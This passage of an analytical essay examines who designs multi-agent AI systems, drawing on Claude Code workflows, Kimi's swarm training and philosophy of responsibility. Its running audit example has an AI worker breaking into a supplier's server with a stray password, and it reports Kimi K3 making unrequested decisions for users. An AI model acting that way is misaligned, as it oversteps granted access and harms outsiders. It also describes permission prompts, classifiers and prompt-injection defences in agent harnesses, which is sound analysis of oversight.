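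The engineers also describe six patterns that Claude might combine, such as splitting a task and merging the results, having one worker attack another's findings, or running a tournament between rival attempts. Claude Code also includes a reference for Claude to use when it writes scripts. So the model composes the agent using patterns and guidance that people at Anthropic supplied. It can still be the agent's author, just as an architect who uses standard staircases and window frames is still the author of a building. But if Claude gave every audit the same structure regardless of the code, the people who wrote the reference would have the better claim to authorship.

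Users can also take over the design. In one of the engineers' sample prompts, the user asks for agents to criticise a business plan from the perspectives of an investor, a customer and a competitor, which leaves Claude little to decide about who the workers are. In another, the user asks for a workflow that searches six months of messages about incidents for recurring causes that nobody has reported, which leaves nearly all the design decisions to Claude. In larger projects, it can be harder to tell afterwards who designed what. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner used dynamic workflows to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The port took eleven days and produced roughly 750,000 lines of code, with 99.8% of the existing tests passing. In one workflow, hundreds of agents translated files, and each file had two reviewers. Anthropic credits both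 Sumner and the workflows, so its account doesn't show whether Sumner or Claude decided on two reviewers.

With a setting called ultracode, Claude also decides which tasks warrant a workflow, and it may turn one request into several workflows: one to understand the code, one to change it and one to check the change. But a user can also save a script and run it again next month. Claude wrote that script too, but for an earlier task, and a person chose to reuse it. The argument that the model composes the agent at runtime therefore applies best to scripts that Claude writes afresh for an open-ended request.

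### The fifty-worker episode

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent plans an investigation and starts workers to search in parallel. Early versions produced compositions that Anthropic's engineers did not want. The agents made mistakes such as starting 50 workers for a simple query, searching endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracting one another with updates.

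The engineers responded mainly by rewriting prompts. They added rules for matching the number of workers to the task: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, 2 to 4 workers making 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than 10 workers for complex research. They also told the lead agent to give every worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. Until then, it had been sending instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one worker researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

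One argument that the model composes the agent is that nobody asked for 50 workers. The engineers regarded the number as an error and found such errors by watching the system run. If permitting the model to spawn workers had made them the designers of whatever followed, they would have designed the behaviour they were trying to get rid of. Even under the new rules, the model, as lead agent, still had to judge how complex a query was and what each worker should do.

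The same facts can also support the view that the developer designs the agent. The engineers saw a result they disliked, changed some text and, by their account, got a better one. Being able to do that gave them a good deal of control over what they were making. Anthropic went through the same cycle of trying, watching and adjusting with Claude Code's depth limit a year later.

I think the two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different features of the system. The model chose the number 50, whether or not training had predisposed it to choose numbers like that, while the engineers set the range of 2 to 4. A developer can take over a choice from the model by adding a few lines to a prompt, but only after somebody has noticed that the model is making it.

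The episode is weak evidence for anything more precise. The account is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't report how often the mistake happened before and after the change. If the earlier prompt urged thoroughness, the engineers were also partly responsible for the 50 workers. Anthropic adds that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably alter how the workers behave, so a developer who takes back one choice may unintentionally change others. Models can also help write the corrections. The engineers found that Claude 4 models could diagnose a faulty prompt and suggest improvements, and an agent they built to rewrite tool descriptions cut the time later agents took by 40%.

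### The responsibility gap

The philosophical version of this position is older than products like these. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that some machines do things for which no human can fairly take responsibility. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, at least an implicit one, that specifies what it will do. Operators who follow the manual take responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification.

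Machines that learn during use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a command to wait, and the manufacturer could not have predicted that it would, because the lift had changed its own parameters since it was installed.

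Matthias describes how programmers have gradually lost control over their programs. Someone who writes every statement of a program can explain and correct it. The designer of a neural network chooses its structure but can't directly read what it has learned. In genetic programming, where software breeds programs by variation and selection, machine-generated code "gets between the programmer and his product", and the programmer becomes a "creator of software organisms". A dynamic workflow likewise puts machine-generated code between the firm that configured an assistant and the workers that run.

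The parallel is limited because Claude normally writes something new during a run without changing its own parameters. Matthias also worried less about systems built from explicit rules, because people can inspect and correct them. People can inspect a workflow script too, and anyone who reads JavaScript could find the dropped files in "audit-routes" before the first worker starts. The workers, however, are as opaque as the networks he had in mind.

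Even if Matthias is right, his argument only partly supports the case for the model. He attributes the machine's errors to the machine and not to its designer, but he doesn't hold the machine responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. He also allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. By the same reasoning, the audit firm could be responsible for deploying an assistant with an unrestricted shell, regardless of who composed the workers. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap still had no accepted solution and was widening.

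Others deny that a responsibility gap exists. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sets out Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma in which neither case leaves a gap. If we can trace a machine's action back to a human, that human is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then the demand for a responsible party was mistaken.

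The second half of the dilemma may settle the question of blame, but it would not satisfy the supplier in the audit example. The supplier has to investigate a break-in and change its passwords, and it will want somebody to pay. Danaher mentions a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that treats compensation, blame and public explanation as separate gaps, so showing that nobody deserves blame closes only one of them.

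*Find the Gap* (2024) offers a different reply, which seems to me more damaging to Matthias. It points out that people routinely act with incomplete knowledge and control, and that we hold one another responsible anyway. If so, a developer can't escape responsibility just by showing that the composition was unforeseeable. But this reply is about who is responsible for the composition, and it leaves open who made it.

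### Cause, authorship and answerability

Someone who says that the model built the agent might mean that the model caused the composition, authored it, or is responsible for it. Each claim needs different evidence.

Causation is easy to establish, but it doesn't settle much about who designed the agent. In the audit example, the model's tool calls made the harness start three workers, but the user's request and the firm's permission were causes too. An outsider can also be a cause. Until version 2.1.210 of Claude Code, the word "ultracode" could start a workflow when it reached the conversation in a comment on a proposed code change. The commenter would have caused the workflow without writing any of it.

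The author of a program or plan, as people use the word, is whoever made the choices that explain its form. Hardly anyone calls a compiler the author of the processor instructions it produces, because the programmer's text already determines what those instructions must do. The request to check a supplier's exposure determined much less, since it did not specify three workers or direct the tester to the supplier's server. The model has a good claim to authorship when the developer and the user leave that much open, but very little when the user has named the workers and their tasks.

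Answerability is the hardest to attribute to the model. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, takes the idea from the philosopher David Shoemaker, for whom an agent is answerable if it could in principle give its reasons for doing one thing instead of another. Tigard accepts that machines are not answerable in the full sense, which he ties to human capacities, but he suggests designing some of them to recognise a demand for answers and respond to it. A language model already does something similar. If asked why it sent the tester to the supplier's server, the orchestrator will produce a fluent explanation, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that shaped its choice, and it can't pay the supplier's costs.

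Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsibility." *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) notes that some writers on the responsibility gap use it to mean deserving punishment, while others mean an obligation to explain and justify conduct. The case for the model doesn't depend on either meaning, because a model can be the author of a composition even if no one could sensibly punish it or demand an apology.

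Composing the agent doesn't automatically make the assistant the author of the login either. A workflow script can't access files or the shell itself, so only a worker can do something like try a password. If the assistant had written a script for the audit, it would have included the tester's task but not the login. The tester was also a separate instance, working from the orchestrator's message. Even if both instances ran on the same model, saying that "the model" both composed the agent and tried the login would conflate decisions made with different information.

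### Whether the model is only an instrument

An obvious objection is that only people make things, not instruments. Someone who divides two long numbers on a calculator doesn't know the answer beforehand, but nobody says the calculator did the thinking or deserves the credit. On this view Claude is a more elaborate calculator, and it doesn't matter that the firm couldn't foresee what Claude would compose.

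The comparison fails because the two numbers determine the answer, while the request for an audit leaves open how the agent is composed. Two competent security consultants given the same request would divide the work differently, and each would have designed their own division. Settling something that people left open isn't enough to make the model an author, since dice can also settle such things. But unlike a dice roll, the model's choices depend on the task and usually make some sense for it.

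A critic can still object that authorship requires intentions and that a model has none. Whether models have intentions is a difficult question. If the critic is right on both points, the particular arrangement in the audit example may have had no author, since the firm intended only that there be some arrangement and the user may not have thought about workers.

Crediting the model with the design need not excuse the people around it, though I suspect the objection often comes from a fear that it will. Danaher describes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's proposal that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, as they can for other people, without controlling the immediate causes of what those machines do. An employer who acknowledges that a clerk drafted a letter is still responsible for it.

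Calling the model an instrument also doesn't settle whose instrument it is. The user gave it the task, the firm gave it the tools, and the trainer shaped how it tends to divide work.

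## The case that training designed the disposition to spawn

The orchestrator in the audit example started three workers, although it could have run the same checks itself. The firm allowed it to start workers but did not require it to, and the user never mentioned them. The model's readiness to delegate therefore probably came at least partly from its training. On this view, a company that trains a model to split up work has designed that readiness, and so has designed part of every composition it leads to.

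The argument works only for dispositions that the trainer set out to produce. Everything a language model does depends on its training somehow, so dependence alone proves as little here as it did for the developer. The trainer must have selected for delegation, and companies rarely publish enough to show whether they did. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 papers, benchmarks and systems and found the clearest public example of such training in Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public material on Codex and Claude Code describes how their workers run, but according to Zhang it doesn't disclose whether either company trained its models to coordinate them.

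### Training the orchestrator and freezing the workers

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with a mode called Agent Swarm, which can run up to 100 workers. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report from February, calls the training method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. For K2.5, a better attempt was one that scored above the average of several attempts at the same problem.

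In Moonshot's tests, the orchestrator had one tool for creating workers and another for giving them tasks. The creation tool takes a name and a system prompt, so the model writes even the worker's standing instructions. In Claude Code, a developer can write those in advance.

This training adjusted only the orchestrator's decisions. The workers ran on earlier saved versions of the model, which were frozen, so they did not learn. The Kimi Team chose this arrangement because it is hard to tell which agent is at fault when a group fails. A group can reach a correct answer despite one worker's blunder, or a wrong one even though most workers did well. With the workers frozen, their reports function in training as facts about the orchestrator's surroundings, much like search results.

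Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a help page as of August 2026, compares the orchestrator to a coach whose players stay the same, and claims this gives "clear accountability". This is accountability in an engineer's sense, since it settles which model to adjust after a bad result but not who should answer to an outsider whom a worker harms.

### A bonus for delegating that fades away

Each attempt earns a reward with three terms:

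reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the attempt solved the task. The orchestrator earns r_parallel for starting workers and r_finish according to how many of them complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much these two bonuses count.

The Kimi Team added r_parallel to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator has workers available but does everything itself. It's easy to see how a model could get stuck there. A model that has barely practised delegating will do it badly, so its first attempts may score worse than working alone, and training then steers it away from delegating before it can improve. (Moonshot's help page uses the same term for handing everything to a single worker.)

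An orchestrator that gets a bonus for starting workers can collect it by starting many workers needlessly. The Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism and added r_finish, a reward for finished subtasks, to discourage it. But a worker with a trivial task will also finish, so r_finish alone can't rule out spurious parallelism.

Both weights fall to zero over the course of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ₁ starts at 0.3 and λ₂ at 0.2. In one attempt the orchestrator works alone and earns 0.5 for its answer and no bonus. In another it starts four workers, two of them finish, and the answer is worth only 0.3. If r_parallel is 1 for that attempt, the total is

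0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7

and training favours the attempt with the worse answer. Once both weights reach zero, the same attempts score 0.5 and 0.3, and training favours working alone. The orchestrator will keep delegating only if it has meanwhile become good enough at it to score better on the task itself.

The bonus may explain the model's habit of delegating, even though it had gone by the end of training. The Kimi Team describes serial collapse as a local optimum, a place where training can settle although something better exists. Without the bonus, a model trained on the same tasks might have settled there and never learned to delegate well. The bonus's removal therefore doesn't establish that the model delegates simply because delegating works.

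The Kimi Team reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. But it doesn't publish the reward weights or the schedule for reducing them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came after the bonus had faded.

### Counting only the slowest worker

The Kimi Team also limited how long a run could take, and the way it counted favours delegation. It divides a run into stages. In each stage the main agent either uses a tool itself or starts a group of workers that run side by side. The stage costs the main agent's own steps plus those of the slowest worker, and adding up the stages gives the critical steps:

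critical steps = Σ (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running worker)

If the main agent takes one step to start three workers, and they take 12, 8 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 12 = 13 critical steps. The agents took 1 + 12 + 8 + 10 = 31 steps in total. If the main agent did the workers' 30 steps itself, all 30 would count. Under a limit of, say, 20 critical steps, it would run out of steps, but the group would finish.

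The measure also favours some ways of dividing the work over others. Three workers with ten steps each would count as 11 critical steps instead of 13, and six workers with five steps each would count as 6. So the trainer has influenced whether the orchestrator delegates, how many workers it starts, and how evenly it divides the job.

This count does little to discourage waste. If the orchestrator adds a fourth worker that takes 12 useless steps, the total rises from 31 to 43, but the critical steps stay at 13. The Kimi Team points out that pointless workers bring little benefit under its measure, but the measure doesn't penalize them either. Its general training also rewards saving tokens, the units of text that a model processes, though the Kimi Team doesn't explain how that reward applies to workers. A company that had limited total steps would presumably have ended up with a less wasteful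 orchestrator. Favoring speed over fewer total steps was a design decision that developers inherit when they use the model.

### Tasks too long for one agent

The training tasks also favoured spawning workers, although none of the prompts told the model to work in parallel. Some tasks required the model to look up many unrelated things, and others to follow several lines of reasoning and combine them late. Others imitated real workloads, such as analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would have trouble finishing these tasks within the limits on reasoning steps and tool calls.

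If no one told the model to delegate, it may have discovered delegation by itself, which seems to support calling the model the designer. The Kimi Team writes that the model learned "whether, when, and how to parallelize" from feedback and exploration, and Moonshot's help page calls the swarm a structure "designed by AI, not humans".

However, selecting the tasks can steer a model as effectively as instructing it. An examiner who permits teams and sets a paper too long for any one candidate to finish can expect many teams without telling anyone to form one. The Kimi Team acknowledges that it chose tasks for which parallel strategies are "naturally favored". *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's launch announcement, states more bluntly that the purpose of counting critical steps is to "force parallel strategies to emerge". Moonshot AI can therefore hardly call the model's resulting disposition to spawn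 workers an accident.

Moonshot's two descriptions can both be right. The company designed the tendency to form groups of workers, while the model selects each group's members and assigns their tasks.

### Results and later releases

In February the Kimi Team reported that Agent Swarm raised K2.5's score on WideSearch from 72.8% (72.7% in the results table) to 79.0%. WideSearch tests how well a system collects many pieces of information from the web. The score is item F1, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system returned. The team averaged four runs and allowed the orchestrator and each worker 100 steps, so a run with ten workers could take up to 1,100 steps.

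It also reported that the swarm reached target F1 scores between 30% and 70% 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the largest saving at 70%. These figures don't cover how long the runs that scored 79.0% took. As the target rose, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come more from extra context than from dividing work well. Each worker has its own context, so a swarm can read far more than a single agent before running out. On WideSearch, a single K2.5 agent that overran its context failed the task. The results on BrowseComp, which requires long chains of web research, show how much this can matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the April 2026 announcement of the next model, gives newer figures.

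| Test and model | Single agent | Single agent that drops older material when its context fills | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch, K2.5 | 72.7 | Not given | 79.0 |
| WideSearch, K2.6 | Not given | 80.8 | Not given |
| BrowseComp, K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, K2.6 | Not given | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm test, K2.5 | 41.6 | Not given | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, K2.5's swarm scored almost 18 points higher than the plain single agent, but only 3.5 points higher than a single agent that discarded old material. The swarm also made a large gain on the in-house test, but Moonshot designed that test's tasks to reward parallel work. K2.6 working alone scored higher on WideSearch than K2.5's swarm, but the two runs handled context differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

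Moonshot raised the maximum number of workers from 100 to 300 with K2.6. A swarm may still be worth using for its speed. But when delegation adds only about three points of accuracy, the task provides less reason to delegate, and the trainer's preference for speed explains more of the model's tendency to delegate.

The results can't show how much of the delegation comes from training, because the Kimi Team doesn't compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that has the same tools. The test setup also encouraged delegation. According to the description of the task-assignment tool, the model could launch agents "concurrently whenever possible". On BrowseComp the orchestrator had only 15 steps while each worker had 100, so it could hardly have done much of the research alone. Zhang adds that nobody has independently verified Moonshot's figures for the scale of its swarms.

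### Habits that trainers did not want

Moonshot's next model shows that trainers also produce habits they don't want. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's July 2026 launch announcement, lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. When the user's intent is ambiguous or a small problem comes up, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to its emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training. The warning doesn't mention workers, but Agent Swarm ran on K3 by August, and an orchestrator that settles ambiguities too readily will pass its guesses to its workers in its delegation messages.

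Moonshot worked to make K2.5 ready to delegate, but it apologises for K3's proactiveness, which also came from training. In Bratman's terms, Moonshot expects K3 to overstep at times but doesn't intend it to. Releasing the model anyway may well make the company partly responsible for what happens.

Models can also delegate too little or too much. Moonshot used the training reward to keep its orchestrator from working alone, while Anthropic dealt with the fifty-worker episode mainly through the prompt. A company can therefore use either training or the product's instructions to set how readily a model delegates, and an outsider who watches the model delegate can't easily tell which it used.

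Some decisions may also go untrained. Zhang's survey divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start workers, which worker to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. As of 4 May 2026, the survey had found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. When a model keeps searching for something that doesn't exist, it may have a habit that nobody chose.

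### Shaping a policy and designing an instance

Training shapes a policy, the model's general way of responding to situations, and one can object that this is very different from designing anything in particular. A chess teacher who drills a pupil in early sacrifices has not played any of the pupil's games. Likewise, Moonshot's engineers had never heard of the task when a K2.5 orchestrator decided what to tell one of its workers.

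The objection is right about particular compositions, but some of their features recur across many runs. If the pupil gives up a knight in most games, the teacher's instruction explains the pattern better than anything in a single game.

In a run that the Kimi Team published, a user asked K2.5 to analyse 32 gameplay videos, about 24 hours in all, and build a web page from them. The orchestrator started 32 workers, one for each video, and later nine more to cut clips.

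The number 32 came from the user's files. In its reasoning for using workers, the model cited an instruction file's rule to use parallel subagents for large videos. Training may have made the model readier to follow that rule, but whoever wrote the file can also claim some responsibility for the decision. A trained habit better explains the second batch, because the model didn't cite the rule again when it chose to cut the clips in parallel. Only the orchestrator could have written the delegation message for the first clip, which specified a ten-second stretch of a boss fight and included the command for extracting it.

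In the audit example, the trainer's claim to be the designer is strongest for the decision to use several workers at once. The firm's worker types may explain why there were three, and the orchestrator pointed the tester at the supplier's server. If the model shared K3's habit of acting on ambiguous requests, training would also help explain the orchestrator's choice, but that choice would be a side effect of training.

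Training could also have made the login more likely without anyone intending it. Under a reward like K2.5's, the orchestrator earns credit when its workers finish and when the final result is good. A tester that logs in with a stray password finishes its task and supplies an impressive finding. None of the reward's three terms penalizes harm to an outsider, unless the audit's final result is scored lower for it. Other parts of a model's training may well discourage break-ins, so this gap in one published reward doesn't show how the finished model would behave.

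### When the trainer and the developer are strangers

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so other companies can run them without its involvement. NVIDIA, for instance, offers K2.6 to its own customers. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* advertises the model's ability to coordinate 300 workers and adds that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it.

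Developers can also put such a model in a harness from a third company. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the published weights, reports that K3 scored 72.9 on an in-house coding test in Moonshot's own harness and 73.7 in Claude Code. A firm that ran the audit assistant this way would have a model trained by Moonshot and a spawning tool supplied by Anthropic, with caps and worker types of its own.

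When one company trains the model and sets its limits, it can at least notice that a trained habit fits badly with a limit and change either one. When outside developers deploy Moonshot's model, Moonshot doesn't know what tools they will grant, how many workers their harnesses will allow or what their users will ask for. The developers know those things, but all they know about the training is what Moonshot has published, which for K2.5 leaves out the reward weights and most of the tasks.

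A developer can also disrupt trained behaviour without realising it. K3 was trained with its earlier reasoning in context, and Moonshot warns that its output may become highly unstable if a harness fails to pass that reasoning back. K2.5's orchestrator was trained with workers that ran on Moonshot's own models. If a developer pairs it with much weaker workers to save money, it may assign them tasks they can't do. Moonshot itself takes this mixing of models further in Claw Groups, a preview released with K2.6, in which the model coordinates agents that run on any model and belong to different people. Several trainers may therefore have shaped one composition without any contact with each other.

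In these cases the trainer designed a disposition and the developer set the conditions in which it operates, but neither designed the combination. Once the weights are public, Moonshot can only offer advice. It tells anyone who needs K3 to stay within definite boundaries to write explicit constraints into the system prompt or the project's instruction file. A developer who reads that advice, grants K3 an unrestricted shell and writes no constraints has knowingly left the disposition unconstrained, but a developer who gets the model through a reseller may never see the advice.

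## The case that whoever approves the plan becomes its author

Suppose the assistant in the audit example had shown the user its plan for the three workers before any of them started, and the user had approved it. One could argue that the composition would then be the user's, because they had looked at this particular arrangement and chosen to run it.

The user can intend this composition, including its details, before it runs. The firm intended only workers of some kind, the trainer intended at most a readiness to delegate, and people disagree about whether the model intends anything. In Bratman's terms, the user who wanted the audit has also accepted a way to complete the plan for it.

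Accepting someone else's draft often makes it one's own. Professional drafters write most bills, but people attribute the law to the legislature that passed it. However, a client who accepts an architect's drawings doesn't become the architect. The approver decides that the thing should exist in this form, but someone else may have worked out the form. In the audit, the model still did that work, so the user would be an author in the way a legislature is, alongside the drafter. The strength of the user's claim depends on how much of the draft they saw.

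### Dictating, approving and switching on

A user who specifies the workers can be called the plan's author without relying on approval. In June 2026 OpenAI suggested a prompt for trying Codex in which the user asks for a review of a set of code changes on six numbered points, including security, bugs and unreliable tests. The user also tells Codex to start one agent per point, wait for all of them and summarise each result. The model has little to compose beyond the delegation messages, though it still has some interpreting to do. The fourth point, for example, is just the word "Race", which presumably refers to race conditions (errors that depend on which of two operations finishes first).

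How much a request leaves to the model also depends on how the user makes it. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user names a worker in ordinary words, Claude still decides whether to delegate, but typing @ and picking the worker from a list tells Claude to run it for that task.

At the other extreme, a user turns on automatic delegation before there is any composition to read, and the model later decides when to use workers and which ones. The argument from approval matters most in cases between these extremes, where the model drafts a plan and a person accepts it.

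### What Claude Code asks before a workflow runs

After Claude writes a workflow script, the terminal version of Claude Code can show the user the planned phases and let them run the workflow, view the raw script or cancel. The user can also open the script in an editor or attach a comment to their answer. Whether this prompt appears depends on the permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's consent. Anthropic gave these rules as of 25 October 2026.

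| Permission mode | When Claude Code asks about a workflow |
|---|---|
| Manual, which prompts for permission, and accept edits, which lets file changes through | Before every run, unless the user has chosen not to be asked again about that workflow in that project |
| Auto, in which a classifier reviews actions | At the first launch only, and not even then if ultracode is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
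| Single-command runs and programs built on Anthropic's developer kit | Never; permission rules, the classifier, a hook or the host program can allow the launch |

Only the modes in the first row require approval for each new plan. Claude Code offers the option to stop asking only for workflows that the user runs by name, such as saved ones, and not for a script that Claude has just written.

In auto mode, Claude Code records the user's first approval in their settings and starts later workflows without a prompt. If a user accepts a script for tidying documentation in June, the harness counts that as consent to a supplier audit in October, even though the user approved a feature after seeing one example of what it does.

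In the last row, the approver may be someone other than the user. If the firm in the audit example built its assistant on the developer kit, the firm's code could approve every workflow on the user's behalf. The developer would then be the approver again, having decided before the plan existed.

Even a user who gets the full prompt may see little of the design. For example, a list of phases wouldn't show that "audit-routes" drops any file whose worker fails. To learn that, the user would have to open the script and understand its last line.

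A plan can also be approved without anyone reading it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page from October 2026, describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which the workers are full sessions that message one another. Once the feature is on, Claude may form a team that nobody requested and launch it without the user's confirmation. A user can have these teammates plan before they act. Each teammate then works in read-only mode until its plan is ready, and asks the lead session to approve it. Claude Code grants the request immediately, without review by the lead or a person. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts.

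### Consent before there is a plan

Ultracode, the Claude Code setting under which Claude plans a workflow for each substantive task, removes several checks. In auto mode, it skips the first-launch prompt. It also turns off the warning that normally appears when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, and it lifts the limit of 20 simultaneous workers that Claude starts with the Agent tool. Anthropic explains that turning ultracode on "already opts you in to large runs".

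That is a reasonable account of what the user agreed to, and it concerns size. Such a user had no particular arrangement in mind, much like a developer who grants permission to spawn workers. A user who combines ultracode with manual mode still gets a prompt for each run and can approve the actual plans.

Codex, which in June still waited for an explicit request, has also moved towards delegating without being asked. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 with a setting called ultra that coordinates four agents in parallel by default, and its developer notes for the model mention an "ultra mode in Codex". In its September manual, OpenAI describes Ultra delegating without being asked in a passage on ChatGPT Work. It is therefore likely that Codex does the same, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

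*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, a post on an independent blog, is more definite. It lists three modes in the version of Codex released on 22 June 2026: disabled, explicit-request-only and proactive, in which Codex may start workers whenever the system determines this would be useful. But it also says that a project's instruction file can't trigger delegation in the explicit-request mode, whereas OpenAI's September manual allows Codex to delegate when such instructions call for it. Codex may have changed over the summer, or the post may be wrong, so its names for the modes are unconfirmed.

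A user who turns on ultra may not have chosen even the number of workers, since OpenAI set the default of four. In a guide for people building on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says the model has a strong sense of how many subagents to start and when, and that instructions can steer it. A user who writes such instructions has a better claim to the result than one who only chose the top setting.

### Saving a script and running it again

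Approval can also come after a run. If the run went well, a Claude Code user can select it, press a key and save its script as a command. The user can save the script in their own folder or in the project, where everyone who copies the repository gets it. A plugin can distribute it more widely.

From then on, the composition is a fixed program. A later user types the command's name, with optional input such as a list of issue numbers, and the harness runs the same orchestration. Claude Code blocks scripts from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that a relaunched run makes the same calls to workers. The number of workers can still vary if it depends on what an earlier worker reports, and each worker still picks its own steps.

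I think saving a script is better evidence of adoption than pressing yes before it runs. The person who saves it has usually seen what it produced and wants more of the same. Saving it is then like a company ratifying a deal that its representative made without authority. If the person also read the script and changed a few lines, it would be hard to deny that the design is now partly theirs. But a user can save a script without reading it. Someone who liked the report from "audit-routes" could save the script without noticing the dropped files, and every later audit would have the same flaw.

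Colleagues who run the command are further removed from the plan. In manual mode, a colleague sees the phases at the first launch and can choose never to be asked again about that workflow name in that project. If somebody later edits the script under the same name and the choice still holds, the colleague will run a version they never had the chance to refuse. Names can also mislead when a project workflow and a personal one share a name, because Claude Code runs the project's version.

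Once the script is saved, the model no longer composes the plan at runtime. Claude drafted it once, someone decided to keep it, and someone else may have revised it. The people who maintain the script are in roughly the same position as programmers who maintain code they didn't write. They may not have come up with its structure, but they can read, change or delete it, so the excuse that a model wrote it gets a little weaker with each release in which they leave it unchanged.

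### How the software marks who is speaking

Even after a user approves a script, the classifier in auto mode doesn't count the script's prompts as the user's requests. The harness thus separates permission to run a script from authority for everything in the prompts it sends to workers. This separation may count against the claim that approving a plan makes its text the user's own.

It applies the same caution elsewhere:

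- The keyword "ultracode" now starts a workflow only from a prompt that a person typed.
- The harness denies workers' reports the user's authority, and it marks the notification that delivers a background worker's report as an automated event.
- A teammate can't approve a permission prompt for the user. If the harness denies a teammate an action, the teammate can't get around the denial by passing the action to another. In auto mode the classifier treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted input.

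These rules count somewhat against the argument from approval, since the vendor doesn't treat approving a plan as adopting every sentence in it. But the rules exist mainly for security. A worker may have read a web page containing hostile instructions, and the harness has to avoid giving those instructions the user's authority.

The marking of script text is also a poor guide to who wrote it, because the harness records how the text reached the worker. Anthropic states the rule for any prompt that a script passes to a worker, so the rule seems to cover even a script that the user wrote by hand.

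### Whether people read what they approve

The manuals describe what a user can see, but not how often users look. Some signs suggest that vendors expect prompts to be a nuisance. Anthropic lists "Too many permission prompts" among the problems users may have with agent teams, and recommends approving common operations before the teammates start. It gives similar advice for long workflows. This is sensible if a user would otherwise get dozens of requests to run the same test command, but it also means users make more of their decisions before they know what the workers will do.

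Parallel workers make careful review harder. In Codex, as of June, an approval request could come from a worker whose thread the user wasn't viewing. The request was labelled with its thread, and the user could press a key to open the thread before answering. A user who skipped that step judged the command without seeing the work that led to it. In Claude Code, a user can answer a background worker's prompt with a choice that applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. A quick approval of this kind for one worker may therefore authorise later actions by others.

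A vendor's overall approval rate wouldn't reveal much by itself. If users accept 95 plans out of 100, the plans may be good or the users may not be reading them. Anthropic suggested that growing trust may help explain why the longest turns in Claude Code got longer, but that trust could also reflect either good results or less checking. A more useful study would put a visible flaw into some of the plans and count how many users caught it, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. It would also separate users who opened the script from those who saw only the phases. Without such evidence, a recorded yes proves that the person permitted the plan but is only a weak sign that they adopted the design.

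### What approval has to involve

Approval can make someone an author only of the parts of the plan they have seen. A user who read a list of phases has adopted the division of work, and one who opened the script has also adopted the tasks written in it. In the audit example, a user who read the tester's task would have seen that the model took "exposure" to include the supplier's own server. If the user noticed this and went ahead, they adopted that interpretation, and it's no longer fair to attribute it to the model alone.

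The person approving the plan has to understand it, not just see it. The raw script is JavaScript, so the option to view it may be of little use to a manager who doesn't program. The approver needs to know roughly which workers there will be, what each one has to do and what it can access. They don't need to predict every step, since the designer of an ordinary organisation can't do that either. A worker's access is easy to miss because its tools and credentials may come from settings outside the plan.

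The person must also have been able to say no. Claude Code's prompt lets the user cancel or comment, and a comment may change the plan, so the user can help draft it. Once a workflow is running, the user can stop it, but it pauses for a decision only when a worker needs permission to act. Anthropic therefore recommends running each stage as its own workflow when someone wants to sign off between stages. The audit's user could have asked for a first workflow that only listed the supplier's systems, then decided whether to have them tested.

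Approving the plan would still not mean approving the login, which the plan didn't mention. In manual mode, the tester's command would normally have triggered its own prompt. If the user saw an attempt to log in to the supplier's server and allowed it, they would be much more closely connected to the break-in than if they had only approved the plan. But if the firm had allowed all shell commands in advance to avoid interruptions, the user would never have seen that prompt.

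## How much the caps decide

A person who approves a plan chooses from what the caps already allow. The firm in the audit example allowed six workers in total, three worker types and a depth of 1. These limits are simple enough that we can count exactly how many arrangements they left to the model.

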